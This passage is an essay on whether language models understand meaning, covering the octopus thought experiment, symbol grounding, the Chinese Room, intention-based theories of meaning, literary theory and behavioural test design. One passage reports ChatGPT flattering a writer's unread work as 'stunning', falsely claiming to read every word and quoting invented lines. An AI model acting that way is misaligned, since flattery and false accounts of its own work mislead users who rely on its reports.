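The definition also covers fiction, since Bender and Koller allow an intent to be about a purely hypothetical world in the speaker's mind. It does not mention feeling or consciousness, so a machine that reliably recovered people's intents from their words would understand those words by this definition, even if it felt nothing.

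### Why text might not be enough

Bender and Koller define meaning (M) as a set of pairs, each matching an expression with the intent it communicates. They point out that a language model's training text contains only the expressions, so adding more text adds only more expressions.

They illustrate this with the programming language Java. Suppose a model is trained on all the well-formed Java code on GitHub, but its training data never shows what any program does with an input. The model would not be able to run a program, because the code alone doesn't include that information. Likewise, a model trained on English text and a separate set of unlabelled photographs couldn't count how many dogs in a picture are jumping.

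Children don't learn a language from form alone. Bender and Koller cite a report that Dutch-speaking children who chose to watch German television didn't learn German from it, and an experiment in which babies learned to distinguish Mandarin sounds from a live speaker but not from a recording. These findings are good evidence about children, but weaker evidence about a system that reads more than a person could in many lifetimes.

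Colleagues objected to the Java example because much of the code on GitHub comes with unit tests, which are short programs that specify what another program should return for a given input. The text therefore does pair some programs with their expected results. Bender and Koller accept this, but reply that a learner could use the tests only if its developer had equipped it to recognise them, and that it would then be learning from more than form.

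Writing about people is full of something like unit tests. Advice columns, for instance, explain what a husband's silence probably means, and a model can learn from these explanations without anyone labelling them. But the explanations are also made of words, so a sceptic can say that the model has linked one form to another without connecting either to anything outside language.

### The octopus

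Bender and Koller's thought experiment begins with two English speakers, A and B, stranded on separate islands, who send each other messages through an undersea cable. O, a hyper-intelligent octopus, taps the cable. O knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is very good at finding statistical patterns, and in time it learns to predict B's replies very accurately. Then it gets lonely, cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place.

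At first, A and O exchange small talk about their days, and Bender and Koller think the octopus might get away with it.

Next, A invents a coconut catapult, sends detailed instructions for building one, and asks for suggestions. O doesn't know what "rope" or "coconut" refers to, so it can't try the design. It has noticed that B often answered messages about ropes and nails with "Cool idea, great job!", so it sends that. A may well accept the reply, but only because she supplies all of its meaning herself.

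Finally, an angry bear chases A. She grabs some sticks and asks how to make a weapon from them. O can't help, which would have exposed the deception, but the bear eats A before she notices.

The bear episode is in effect a prediction about what text-only systems cannot do. Bender and Koller tried it on GPT-2, OpenAI's predecessor to GPT-3, and one of its answers was to strap the sticks to your chest and run away. They also asked GPT-2 to complete "Three plus five equals". None of its five attempts gave eight, and Bender and Koller suggested that such sums were beyond any pure language model. This was wrong, since GPT-3, announced the same year, could add two-digit numbers after seeing a few examples. Current assistants also give sensible advice about bears.

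The octopus had only two castaways' messages to learn from, whereas a language model has been trained on thousands of accounts of bears, sticks, knots and narrow escapes. It can infer that sticks are rigid and that people can lash them together, even if it couldn't recognise a stick by sight. The amount of text matters a great deal to whether A gets useful advice, though Bender and Koller said it was irrelevant. They may be right that it doesn't affect whether the octopus knows what a bear *is*.

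They did consider whether O might keep up the pretence with enough text, and answered that it would have to memorise infinitely many replies, because people always have new things to say about their "inner and outer worlds". But besides grasping intents or memorising replies, a system can learn general patterns in how people and objects behave, and apply them to messages nobody has sent before. A machine that does store every reply, like the one the philosopher Ned Block imagined, is a problem for behavioural tests.

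Bender and Koller applied their argument only to systems trained purely to predict strings, so the success of current assistants doesn't refute all of it. They allowed that a system with further data, such as photographs or signs that a message had worked, might learn meaning to the extent that the data reflected people's intents. They mention a listener's emotional stress as one such sign. A modern chatbot that has learned from images and from people's preferences among its answers is therefore outside the argument's scope. Anyone who uses the octopus thought experiment against such a chatbot needs to show that this extra training makes no difference.

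### Comfort over the cable

Bender and Koller let the octopus manage small talk because such messages have "a primarily social function" and don't depend on anyone's physical situation, so the replies only have to be coherent. Much comforting and affectionate talk seems to fit this description. If A writes that the evenings are the worst part, B can reply without identifying an object or building anything. So by their account, a system that had learned no meaning might still console people quite well, and its success would be weak evidence that it understood them.

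Some comforting replies are harder to produce. Suppose A writes, "She'd have been seven today." A reply wishing the girl a happy birthday would be terrible. To avoid it, O has to work out that a child has died, that she was probably A's daughter, and that the date is why today is hard. This takes at least as much inference as the catapult example. But the inference requires earlier messages and a knowledge of how people talk about the dead, both of which can reach O through the cable, so O doesn't need to have seen a coconut. Text-only systems should therefore be at less of a disadvantage with grief than with physical tasks such as carpentry.

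Comfort raises a different problem, which better inference wouldn't solve. If O had somehow sent good instructions for a catapult, A would have had a working catapult, whoever wrote them. But when A mentions the birthday, part of what she wants is for B to be sorry. Even if O's reply matched B's word for word, B wouldn't know what day it was. The intent claim therefore matters most in affectionate talk, where Bender and Koller thought the octopus would find it easiest to pass as B. (An octopus lonely enough to cut a cable might really be sorry for A, which makes it an imperfect stand-in for a language model.)

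### Learning the word "grief" without a loss

The symbol grounding problem, which the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad named in 1990, is the worry that words only ever lead to more words. Harnad imagined someone trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary, where every definition leads to more characters that the learner can't read. His solution was to connect some symbols to sensory experience and build the others from them. A model without sensors can't do this, and *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) describes such a model as inferring the content of a word from its neighbours instead of perceiving it.

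A dictionary defines "grief" in terms of "sorrow" and "sorrow" in terms of "grief". *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) argues that grounding has to include emotion, because many words have emotional connotations and feeling an emotion requires a body. On this view, a model that separates language from emotion can only approximate what words mean.

This is convincing about the feeling itself, since nobody learns what grief feels like from a definition. But people who know the word can also recognise grief in others, tell it from guilt or boredom, and anticipate what it will make someone do, and text may teach much of that. A twenty-year-old who has never lost anyone close can follow a novel about bereavement. That reader has smaller losses to build on, perhaps a dog or a friend who moved away, and a language model has none. Still, readers evidently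 don't need to have experienced the very thing a word refers to in order to understand the word.

Grief also differs from a coconut in that nobody can point to it. *Emergent Communication for Co-constructed Emotion Between Embodied Agents* (2026) contrasts the names of objects, which rest on stable visible regularities, with emotion categories, which lack them. In its experiments, two artificial agents with different bodies still arrived at a shared emotional vocabulary through a kind of naming game. This suggests that sharing such a vocabulary doesn't require a body much like ours, but it doesn't show that an agent could do without a body, because each agent had bodily states of its own to name.

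There is also some evidence that models can learn to link words to the environment without an explicit training objective for doing so. In *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models*, Wu, Ma and colleagues (2025) traced how models use information about the environment when they predict words. They found that attention heads, the components that carry information from one part of the input to another, collected this information in the models' middle layers and used it to support the prediction. This weakens the idea that a predictor can only link words to other words, but linking a word to a scene in the input is much less than the grounding Harnad wanted, and less still than experiencing a loss.

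According to *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025), language models circumvent the grounding problem rather than solve it. They work with text that people have already grounded in their own lives, and add no grounding themselves. That seems a fair description of how a model learns the word "grief". The model could still use the word accurately, since the bereaved people who wrote the text had reason to choose their words with care.

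### The Chinese Room

In 1980 the philosopher John Searle imagined a person who knows no Chinese sitting in a room with rule books. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. The person follows the rules and passes back answers so good that everyone outside thinks the room contains a Chinese speaker. Searle concluded that running a program can't be enough for understanding, because the person runs the program and understands nothing.

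The octopus story resembles this one but relies on a riskier claim. Bender and Koller argue that a text-only system would eventually give answers that reveal its lack of understanding. Better answers therefore count against their argument, but they can't count against Searle's because he assumes from the start that the answers are perfect.

The Chinese Room is also meant to cover more systems than Harnad's dictionary. Grindrod (2024) explains in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* that Searle meant the argument to apply to every computational system, while Harnad was concerned with systems that operate on symbols. Adding a camera might therefore satisfy Harnad but not Searle, who thought that a camera would only pass more symbols into the room. Salvaggio makes a similar point about the railway timetable, which is that live information reaches a model as more text.

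A common reply is that the person is only one part of the room, and that the whole system might understand Chinese even if the person doesn't. Searle answered that the person could memorise all the rules and still not understand. Whichever side is right, Searle assumed from the start that the room's answers are good, so the thought experiment can't be used to predict whether a model's reply will take into account that somebody's mother has died.

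### Whether a model's output means anything

The octopus argument is mainly about whether a system can recover other people's intents from what it reads. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) focus instead on what a model writes. In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, they argue that words have literal meaning only if certain intentions lie behind them, and that language models can't have those intentions.

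To show that intentions matter, Hattiangadi and Schoubye describe a woman called Sita who sees something stuck in a window. She thinks it is a flying mammal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a piece of sports equipment and thinks she is talking about that. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge that Sita said something false. If so, her intention determined what "bat" meant, even though the other reading would have made her sentence true.

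Hattiangadi and Schoubye extend this to pronouns, to words such as "tall" that depend on a comparison, and then to language in general. The same marks could belong to infinitely many possible languages, so something has to connect them to the conventions of English, and they think the speaker's attitudes do. These attitudes don't have to be conscious. In their account, an implicit intention is a connection between an internal representation and behaviour, such as the one between Sita's concept of the animal and her use of "bat".

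If models have no such intentions, their output is like a sentence that an ant accidentally traces in the sand. A passer-by may still read it, in effect pretending that a competent speaker wrote it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye call the result "ersatz meaning", and grant that people can gain real knowledge from it. This is the strongest form of the reader claim, and it implies that "I'm sorry, that must have been hard to hear" has no literal meaning when a chatbot writes it.

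Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, argue that a sentence can be meaningful without an intention behind it. Someone who means to say that cats belong to the family Felidae, but says "rats" by mistake, has said something false and would lose the point in a quiz. Similarly, if a doctor writes "Don't forget the test at 4pm" to their child but accidentally sends it to a nurse, the nurse can reasonably claim to have received an instruction.

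According to Stone and Stojnić, a word has its ordinary meaning when the process that produced it selected that word, and when the word's history connects it to other people's use of it. This also explains Sita's case, because she selected the word for the animal. They argue that language models also select words in the relevant sense, having learned them from text people wrote.

A defender of intentions can point out that the people who make these slips all have intentions and merely failed to carry one out. Grindrod answers, drawing on the philosopher Emma Borg, that people may have needed intentions to establish the conventions of a language without needing them every time they follow one.

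Grindrod agrees with the sceptics that next-token prediction alone probably doesn't give a model mental states that are about the world. But he thinks words can have meaning that doesn't come from the mental states of whoever produces them, and he uses two existing theories to show how.

Gareth Evans distinguished between the producers and the consumers of a name. Producers have met the person and can add to what the community knows about them, while consumers rely on that information. Everyone alive today successfully uses the name "Aristotle" as a consumer. Grindrod suggests that language models are consumers of every name they use, though he drops Evans's further requirement that a speaker intend to take part in the practice of using the name. If we extend the idea to emotion words, a model uses "grief" as a consumer, relying on people who have grieved. The model's position is less unusual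 with fictional characters, since no reader has met Varya either.

Ruth Millikan's theory depends even less on the speaker's mind. She holds that words and phrases survive because they do something useful for speakers and hearers, and that this history gives each new use its meaning. People keep saying "I'm sorry for your loss" because it acknowledges a death. Grindrod argues that a language model has learned when and why people use such phrases, so their function helps explain why the model produces them. That isn't true of the ant, or of a program that only looks at the previous word. On this account, whether a model's words are meaningful depends partly on what it has learned, which researchers can investigate.

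Stone and Stojnić also argue that we can criticise what chatbots say only if it means something. In 2025 the writer Amanda Guinzburg asked ChatGPT for help choosing pieces to send to a literary agent. It called one of them "stunning" and praised its "unflinching emotional clarity", though it hadn't retrieved the text. When she asked whether it was really reading her work, it said it was reading every word, and quoted lines she hadn't written. We want to call these statements false, but a string with no meaning can't be false.

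That isn't quite decisive, because Hattiangadi and Schoubye could say the statements were false within the pretence, much as a character in a novel can tell a lie. The example is still a useful warning about literary praise from a chatbot. Stone and Stojnić think the sentence "your piece is stunning" has its ordinary meaning. They think ChatGPT shouldn't output it, because its calculations don't amount to a genuine aesthetic judgement. They also distinguish between a sentence having a meaning and the chatbot meaning it, so their view counts against the full-strength reader claim but not against the denial of communicative intent.

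### What the training task leaves open

Hattiangadi and Schoubye's other premise, that models lack even implicit intentions, relies on a mistaken claim about how models work. They say that a model encodes "bat" in the same way whether it refers to the animal or the equipment. That is true only when the word enters a transformer. Attention heads then change the word's representation according to the words around it. Stone and Stojnić describe how training separates the two senses of "racket", because one helps to predict "tennis" and the other "din". They cite studies finding that models do distinguish word senses in this way.

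If an implicit intention is a link between an internal representation and behaviour, models may have implicit intentions. Andreas's encyclopedia network had an internal state that corresponded to the type of author, and changing that state changed what the network wrote. Hattiangadi and Schoubye would reply that such states concern only the statistics of tokens. They imagine a community whose language has the same grammar and statistics as English but very different meanings. A model trained on that community's text would be identical to one trained on English, so they argue that neither can be sensitive to meaning.

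This argument is clever, but it requires the statistics of text to stay fixed while the meanings of words change. People write "grief" near mentions of funerals, sleeplessness and unopened wardrobes because grief goes with those things. If "grief" meant delight, either the other words would have to change meaning too, or people would have to live very differently. Text therefore rules out a great many interpretations, though it may not determine a unique one.

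They also argue that models learn only to predict tokens, and so can have beliefs only about tokens. Grindrod replies, much as Alexander does, that the training task doesn't determine what a model learns by doing it. BERT, a Google language model from 2018, learned from text with no grammatical labels, yet researchers could tell from its internal states which words were nouns, which phrases referred to the same thing, and who did what to whom.

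Some mental words are still risky to use about a model. If we ask who Varya hopes will propose and the model answers "Lopakhin", saying that it *knows* this may claim too much. People who know something can usually check it, defend it and change their minds when they turn out to be wrong. A bare language model that predicts the next word does none of this, and an encyclopedia can contain a fact without knowing it. The caution applies less to current assistants, which can look at a photograph or search for the text of the play. Even so, it is clearer to say what the model did, for instance that it identified the right man after someone had changed all the names.

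### Which premises a test could refute

The arguments against understanding combine claims about what models can do with claims about what deserves the name.

| Premise | What would settle it |
|---|---|
| A system trained only on text can't do simple sums | Trying it, and the premise is false |
| Text has too little information for a model to recover what people intend | Tests on unfamiliar situations, and measurements inside models |
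| A model represents both kinds of "bat" identically | Measurements inside models, which show that the premise is false |
| Nobody understands "grief" without a body or a loss | Partly tests of how people and models use the word, and partly a decision about what "understands" includes |
| A sentence has literal meaning only if an intention lies behind it | A theory of meaning |
| Running a program is never enough for understanding | Philosophical argument |

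One kind of claim can easily turn into the other. Bender and Koller discuss systems that learn to translate from separate collections of text in two languages, without any example translations. They write that if these systems became as accurate as ordinary translation programs, this would seem to contradict their conclusion, but they suggest it might instead show that accurate translation doesn't require understanding.

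Someone could do the same with irony or the luggage scene in *The Cherry Orchard*, each time keeping the argument's conclusion but dropping one of its predictions.

Bender and Koller define understanding as recovering the intent from an expression. By this definition, a model that can reliably tell why somebody would write to a friend about a piano tuner understands the message, whether or not its reply expresses any intent.

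## Whether a literary text needs an author's intention to have meaning

Bender and Koller's definition of understanding assumes that there is an intent for the listener to recover. This is easy to accept for the piano message, because somebody typed it and we could ask them what they meant. It is harder to accept for literature. Chekhov's Varya never existed, so we can't check his lines about her against the facts. Bender and Koller allow an intent to concern an imaginary world, but then the meaning depends on what the author had in mind, and critics often know nothing about that. Nobody knows who wrote *Beowulf* or *Gilgamesh*, yet scholars interpret both in great detail.

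In *The Intentional Fallacy* (1946), the critics W. K. Wimsatt and Monroe Beardsley grant that a poem's words "come out of a head, not out of a hat", but deny that the poet's intention is the standard for judging the poem. If the poet succeeded, they argue, the poem itself shows what he was trying to do, and if he failed, a critic has to look outside the poem for an intention that never took effect in it. This argument is about where to look for evidence. Wimsatt and Beardsley took it for granted that a mind had produced the poem, so they didn't consider what to say about words produced without one.

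### The poem on the beach

Steven Knapp and Walter Benn Michaels considered a text that may have no author in "Against Theory", a 1982 essay in *Critical Inquiry*. Lisa Siraganian (2021) retells their example in *Against Theory, now with bots!*. Someone walking on a beach finds the first stanza of Wordsworth's "A Slumber Did My Spirit Seal" in the sand. Then a wave washes up and leaves the second stanza. Knapp and Michaels think the walker can explain this in only two ways. Either an agent capable of intentions, such as a living sea or Wordsworth's ghost, wrote the poem, or erosion and percolation happened to produce the marks. In the second case, they say, the marks "merely seem to resemble words".

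Knapp and Michaels conclude that a text's meaning and its author's intention are the same thing. They thought literary theorists went wrong by separating the two and then arguing about how to connect them. According to Critical Inquiry's description of *Against Theory*, a book about the debate, they were attacking two opposed camps, "objectivists" such as E. D. Hirsch and believers in indeterminacy such as Paul de Man.

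Wordsworth's poem is a good test because no line mentions its main event, a girl's death between the two stanzas. In the first stanza, the speaker thinks of her as someone the years can't touch. In the second, she neither hears nor sees, and turns with the earth among rocks and trees. Critics disagree about the feeling the poem expresses. Cleanth Brooks found shock at her lying inert, while F. W. Bateson found a kind of exaltation at her becoming part of nature. Hirsch thought Wordsworth's outlook at the time made Bateson's reading more likely.

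According to Knapp and Michaels, if waves made the marks, Brooks and Bateson have nothing to disagree about. Yet a walker who didn't know where the marks came from could still work out that the girl had died, using only the marks and a knowledge of English. The critic Toril Moi makes a related objection, that we recognise the words at once and can't stop seeing them as words. Siraganian replies that anyone who reads the marks has already treated them as intentional, whatever they think they are doing.

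Jerry Hobbs (1988), in *Against Confusion*, answered Knapp and Michaels from the point of view of an AI researcher. His intuition about the beach was the opposite of theirs. He thought the marks are words, because otherwise finding them wouldn't be remarkable. But he thought neither intuition was worth much, because the example is so implausible and each side's theory influences what it sees. He turned to ordinary cases instead.

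In one example, a newspaper reported that the Pioneer 10 spacecraft carried a message in the form of a "plague" designed to show where its journey began. The writer had meant "plaque". The misprint is funny only because readers understand what it means, though no author intended that meaning.

In another example, Hobbs types 1129.35 − 959.47 into a pocket calculator, which displays 169.88. Hobbs didn't write that number, and the calculator's designer almost certainly never thought about this subtraction. Saying the calculator intended it would make "intention" trivial. But Hobbs could copy the figure onto a tax return and be legally responsible for it. He contrasts this with a program that prints random English words. If it printed "Ronald Reagan is a communist", nobody would have any reason to believe it, and finding sense in its output would be like seeing a dog in a cloud.

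The calculator exposes a weakness in the beach example, where the marks are both unintended and coincidental. Something can be unintended without being a coincidence, and much of the example's force comes from the coincidence. If the sea produced a relevant stanza whenever somebody on the beach asked it a question, people would stop calling the stanzas accidents, even if they were sure the sea had no mind. A language model's output resembles those stanzas more than the original ones. The process is mechanical, but it was shaped by an enormous number of texts that people did intend, and its output depends on what the user has written. Someone who holds that meaning requires intention can still deny that the output is language, but can't reasonably call its likeness to language accidental.

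### The 2023 forum

Knapp and Michaels asked in 1982 whether computers can speak. They answered that language without intention is impossible, so "the only real issue is whether computers are capable of intentions". Siraganian points out that this is an empirical question. Their essay therefore doesn't establish the intent claim about language models, but it implies that if the claim is true, a model's condolences aren't language at all.

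In June 2023 Critical Inquiry returned to the subject in *Again Theory*, an online forum about "Language, Meaning, and Intent in the Time of Stochastic Parrots". Matthew Kirschenbaum introduced it, and the first contributions were Siraganian's "On Accidental and Parasitic Language" and Hannes Bajohr's "When in Doubt, Go to the Beach".

Siraganian had already defended Knapp and Michaels in the 2021 essay, against the legal scholars Ronald Collins and David Skover. In *Robotica* (2018), Collins and Skover argued that the US Constitution should protect the output of programs such as Siri as free speech. They replaced Wordsworth's poem with a peace symbol that the tide leaves in the sand at a time of political unrest, and said that its meaning comes from whoever sees it. This is the reader claim, that readers supply the meaning themselves. Bender and colleagues use it to tell readers to discount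 a model's text, whereas Collins and Skover used it to argue that courts should protect such text.

Siraganian answers that being useful to somebody doesn't make a program's output language or speech. Siraganian also objects to calling an ocean or a robot an "agent", because agency in law requires consent and intent, so using the word assumes the intention that Collins and Skover say they can do without. Siraganian thought it was as hard to tell whether computers have intentions as it had been in 1982, although the answer still seemed to be no.

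Bajohr (2024) argues in *On Artificial and Post-artificial Texts* that when people read an unknown text, they normally assume that a human wrote it and wanted to say something. In December 1960 a German youth magazine printed a Christmas poem by "electronus", which was really a mainframe computer that Theo Lutz had programmed to combine words from a seasonal list at random. One reader complained about modern poets. Another didn't understand the poem but liked it, and had the impression that "there is something behind it". Only one reader recognised it as a computer's work.

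Lutz's poem fits the reader claim almost perfectly. The program had no representation of Christmas, so readers had supplied whatever they found behind the poem. But they might have sent the same letters if a modern model had written it, so we can't use their impressions to determine whether a program represents its subject.

Bajohr expects that as machine text spreads, people will first become suspicious of everything they read, and may later stop asking who or what wrote it. In *Surface Reading LLMs*, Bajohr (2025) proposes studying the "meaning-effects" of models' writing, especially its style, without first settling whether machines are conscious. This is a sensible way to study how machine text affects culture, but it doesn't explain how a model produces a condolence that suits the situation.

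Adam Katz (2023), in *Presence in Language Learning Models*, thinks Knapp and Michaels's essay was an odd and limiting starting point for the forum, because anyone who accepts their position can say only that ChatGPT's texts aren't really texts. Katz also shows that intention is complicated even when the author is human. A student writing a class essay intends first of all to finish the assignment and get a decent grade, and so imitates whatever the teacher seems likely to count as a strong argument. The teacher may see this strategy more clearly than the student does, and the student may not recognise it as an intention at all. If intention fixes meaning, it isn't obvious which intention does so for that essay.

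### Meaning as a shared pattern

Ted Underwood, another contributor to the forum, thinks language models support a much older theory of meaning. The linguist Ferdinand de Saussure distinguished *langue*, a language as a shared system, from *parole*, what individuals say with it. Each sign in *langue* gets its value from its relations to the others. "Grief" means what it does partly because English also has "sorrow", "regret" and "disappointment". Later French theorists applied similar ideas to literature. In "The Death of the Author", Roland Barthes described a text as a space in which many existing writings mix, and argued that the author's intention does not determine its meaning.

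In *The Empirical Triumph of Theory*, Underwood (2023) argues that the success of language models tends to support theories that treat meaning as collective, because the models work by imitating a large body of writing rather than an individual mind. Underwood finds it ironic that humanists trained on Michel Foucault have rallied around the parrot paper, which connects meaning to individual intention, when their own disciplines developed the alternative. Underwood doesn't even count Knapp and Michaels as allies of that paper, because Bender and colleagues think words need grounding in intent, which assumes that words and intent are separate, and Knapp and Michaels deny that they are.

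However, Underwood points out that language models do better when developers train them not only to predict the next word, but also to distinguish their own words from those of the person they are talking to and to treat a prompt as an instruction. If authors were as dead as Barthes claimed, predicting the next word should have been enough. So even language models, Underwood says, have to make inferences about speakers and intentions.

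Leif Weatherby develops the structuralist case at book length in *Language Machines* (2025), and Farrell (2025) describes it sympathetically in *Cultural theory was right about the death of the author*. Weatherby says that most theories of meaning involve a ladder of reference that eventually reaches something we can touch. Language models produce recognisable language without such a ladder, which he takes as evidence that language is generative first and only then a way of communicating or referring. He grants that a model can write poetry, in the sense of language in new forms, but holds that only a person can write a *poem*, which joins poetry to an intention.

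Weatherby objects that the parrot description belongs to what he calls "remainder humanism". According to the newsletter essay *Drop #51. Poetics is All You Need*, he thinks Bender, the linguist Noam Chomsky and people who worry about existential risk from AI share a sentimental habit that "siloes meaning where we hope, wish, and want it to come from". This may be true of some critics, but Bender and Koller's argument needs an answer whatever their motives were. Weatherby has a better reply to the complaint that models don't understand what they generate. He says that computers also compute without understanding computation.

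Weatherby's defence of machine language doesn't imply that models follow a story. He found that a model could summarise Theodor Adorno and Max Horkheimer's famous *Dialectic of Enlightenment* fairly accurately. When he asked about a colleague's book on Adorno's circle and mathematics, its answers kept returning to the idea that mathematics is "socially constructed", which isn't the colleague's view. Weatherby suspects that little has been written on critical theory and mathematics together, and that the model reproduced what people usually write when the two come up. A model that handled fiction this way might discuss *The Cherry Orchard* well but give an unpublished story the standard interpretation of some better-known one. Somebody could therefore accept both Weatherby's view that a model's output has meaning and the surface claim.

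Hints are also difficult to explain with a theory that finds meaning in the system of signs. The relation between "thermometer" and other words doesn't make a remark about a thermometer a sign of disappointment. A reader has to ask why Varya would say it just then. A commenter on Farrell's review, who studied in Bologna while Umberto Eco worked there, recalls that structuralists tried to remove theory of mind from meaning but found that understanding even very simple sentences required a guess about what the speaker was trying to do.

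Lauren Goodlad also uses Saussure's terms, but to explain what language models lack. In *Putting Humanities in the Loop* (University of California Press, 2026), she points out that a sign in Saussure's theory combines a signifier, the form of a word, with a signified, the concept. Models train only on signifiers. Goodlad thinks critics should pay more attention to *parole*, and to what Jacques Derrida called *vouloir-dire*, which she translates literally as "the desire to say". Her argument is close to Bender and Koller's premise that training text contains form without meaning. The same reply applies to both, since the way people use a word such as "grief" reveals a good deal about what it means.

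### Homer and the truth of fiction

William Benzon, who writes about literature and the mind, used to accept that a model's text lacks communicative intent while denying that models are stochastic parrots. He later came to think, provisionally, that whether the text is meaningful is up to the people who interpret it. He recalled a similar argument among literary critics. Some wanted the author's intention to settle disputes between readings, but most of the authors were dead and some were unknown. It wasn't even clear whether Homer was one person or a scattered group. Benzon concluded that we have only the text.

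Readers can interpret Homer without knowing whose intention they are interpreting, but that doesn't mean there was none. In the last book of the *Iliad*, Priam kisses the hands of Achilles, who has killed his son, and whoever first sang that scene presumably meant something by it. The possibility that the poem came from many singers is a bigger problem for Knapp and Michaels, because if generations of singers altered the scene, its final effect may not match what any one of them had in mind.

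Hobbs gives a clearer example, Japanese linked verse, in which a few poets take turns writing 36 stanzas. Each new stanza has to connect with the one before it, and often changes how people read that earlier stanza, including where it takes place, who is speaking and even what its words mean. The result may surprise and delight the earlier poet. Still, somebody intended each of the two meanings, so collective authorship gives a text several intentions rather than none.

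Mercedes Bunz's 2026 article in *Critical Inquiry* looks instead at how fiction seems true. It is inspired by *Fictional Truth* (1990), in which Michael Riffaterre argued that a story convinces readers mainly through internal consistency and familiar conventions, and much less by matching facts. For example, readers believe in the fog at the start of *Bleak House* because it fits the murkiness of the rest of the chapter, without checking whether it matches historical weather.

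Bunz resists concluding from this account that a system that learns only how words relate to other words is well suited to fiction. She considers the role of *things*, drawing on Bill Brown's work on objects in literature and Hilary Putnam's philosophy of language. She argues that when people communicate meaning, in fiction as well as elsewhere, their language is calibrated differently from language that a model calculates from form alone. The two may look alike but relate to our world in fundamentally different ways. For example, Chekhov's audience had used thermometers and sat through awkward silences, which an early language model had encountered only in text.

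Bunz discusses the first generation of transformer models, but many current ones also learn from images. Even for the early models, arriving at meaning differently doesn't show that they arrive at the wrong meaning. Someone doing Hobbs's subtraction on paper uses a different method from the calculator and gets the same answer, 169.88. If calibration to things matters for reading fiction, we should be able to find scenes that a model misreads because it has never handled the objects in them.

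### Identifying an intention without having one

Most of this debate is about what models write. When a model reads *The Cherry Orchard*, the relevant intentions belong to Chekhov and his characters, and they exist whether or not the model has any. A system can identify an intention without having one. For example, a spam filter can pick out messages whose senders intend to defraud people, though it has no intentions of its own. It may rely on crude surface cues, but that is a fault in its method, unrelated to its lack of intentions.

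Hobbs's theory allows a machine to identify intentions most directly. He treats interpretation as a function of two arguments,

interpretation = F(text, beliefs)

so that a reading should always come with the beliefs that support it. Brooks and Bateson can start from different beliefs about Wordsworth and reach different readings of the same eight lines. A good interpretation, for Hobbs, identifies what the words refer to, makes sense of metaphors, connects the parts of the text, and usually relates the whole to what the author seems to be trying to accomplish. In the luggage scene, the remark about the thermometer connects with the rest of the act once a reader supposes that Varya is waiting for a proposal and can't say so. Readers can never be certain of such a hypothesis, since they have no direct access to anybody's plan. Hobbs adds that none of this depends on consciousness.

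Bender and Koller's definition also allows it, though they doubted that a system could learn to do it from text alone. In slides for a talk on meaning, Bender (2024) notes that people reading an absent author can't ask for clarification or correct a misunderstanding. A language model reading a story is in the same position. If it has learned to represent what sort of person is writing, as Andreas's small network did, it has at least part of the picture of the author that Bender thinks readers rely on.

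For Knapp and Michaels, to interpret a text is to work out what its author intended, and a machine could perhaps do that. But if the machine has no intentions, its answer, "Varya hopes he will propose", only resembles a sentence. They could still treat the answer as an instrument reading, like the height of the mercury in a thermometer, which indicates the temperature without being a statement. Searle would deny that the machine understood the play, however reliable its readings were.

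The theories also differ on which readings are correct. Chekhov called *The Cherry Orchard* a comedy and complained that Konstantin Stanislavski, who directed the first production, had ruined it by making it tragic. If a model calls the play's mood tragic, Knapp and Michaels would have to call that reading wrong, whereas Wimsatt and Beardsley would judge it by the script. All four critics could still agree that Varya wants a proposal and doesn't get one.

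## What a behavioural test must rule out

A model that reads the luggage scene and answers that Varya wants a proposal is right, but may not have followed the scene. Critics have been writing about *The Cherry Orchard* for over a century, and a model trained on their essays could repeat their interpretations. This problem is called contamination, and it occurs when a test, a text or its published interpretations are in a model's training data.

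The philosopher Ned Block (1981) imagined an extreme case in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*. Programmers list every conversation that people could type in an hour and keep those in which one party always replies sensibly, perhaps as Block's Aunt Bertha would. When somebody types sentence A, a machine finds the stored conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and prints its second sentence, B. If the person answers with C, the machine looks for conversations that begin with A, B and C, and so on.

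This machine could console a mourner as well as Aunt Bertha could, yet Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster", because all the intelligence in its replies belongs to the programmers. He compares it to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how a system produces it. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, accepts that the machine lacks intelligence but argues that its linguistic behaviour, not its inner process, shows this. Most people who discuss the example accept Block's narrower point that good answers alone can't prove how a system reached them, which is all we need here.

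### Limits on memory and new inputs

Block raised the obvious objection himself. Suppose there are 10¹⁵ meaningful sentences of twenty words (he calls the figure arbitrary) and an hour's conversation contains 100 of them. The number of possible conversations is then

(10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰

which is more than the number of particles in the universe. Block replied that his machine only has to be logically possible, because he was attacking a definition of intelligence.

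That reply succeeds as an objection to a definition, but it doesn't help explain how a particular program works. A table with one reply to each of Block's 10¹⁵ possible opening sentences would have more than 5,000 entries for each of GPT-3's parameters. So if a program of GPT-3's size replies sensibly to openings drawn at random from that whole set, it must be working out most of its replies from more general patterns.

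New inputs are another problem for a stored table, since one recorded last year contains no answers about this week's news. Block answered that the programmers could imitate an intelligent Robinson Crusoe, who has heard no news for 25 years. But Crusoe could still follow a new story that explained everything a reader needed to know, whereas the table could respond sensibly only if somebody had anticipated it.

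The more realistic worry is a program that combines some stored conversations with a "bag of tricks", a hybrid that Block mentions only briefly. He had in mind Joseph Weizenbaum's 1960s program, which imitated a psychiatrist in about 200 lines of code. If someone typed "My father is afraid of everybody", the program detected the word "father" and responded with a question about what else came to mind about their father. Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private. Emotional conversation is especially easy to imitate this way, because "That sounds hard" is a suitable reply to many messages. A test of whether a model follows feelings must therefore be designed so that neither stored answers nor surface cues help the model pass.

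### What the two claims predict

The alternative to the surface claim is that a model builds some picture of the situation and uses it. A model could do well on familiar material under either claim, so a useful test has to separate familiar wording from the situation the words describe. There are five main ways to do this.

| Design | Prediction of the surface claim | Prediction of its rival | What could mislead |
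|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal pairs: two texts that differ in one small detail that changes the right reading | Nearly the same words get the same answer | The answer changes with the detail | The changed detail may itself be a cue |
| Texts written after training | Accuracy falls, especially for unusual plots | Accuracy stays about the same as on older texts of equal difficulty | New stories often reuse old plots |
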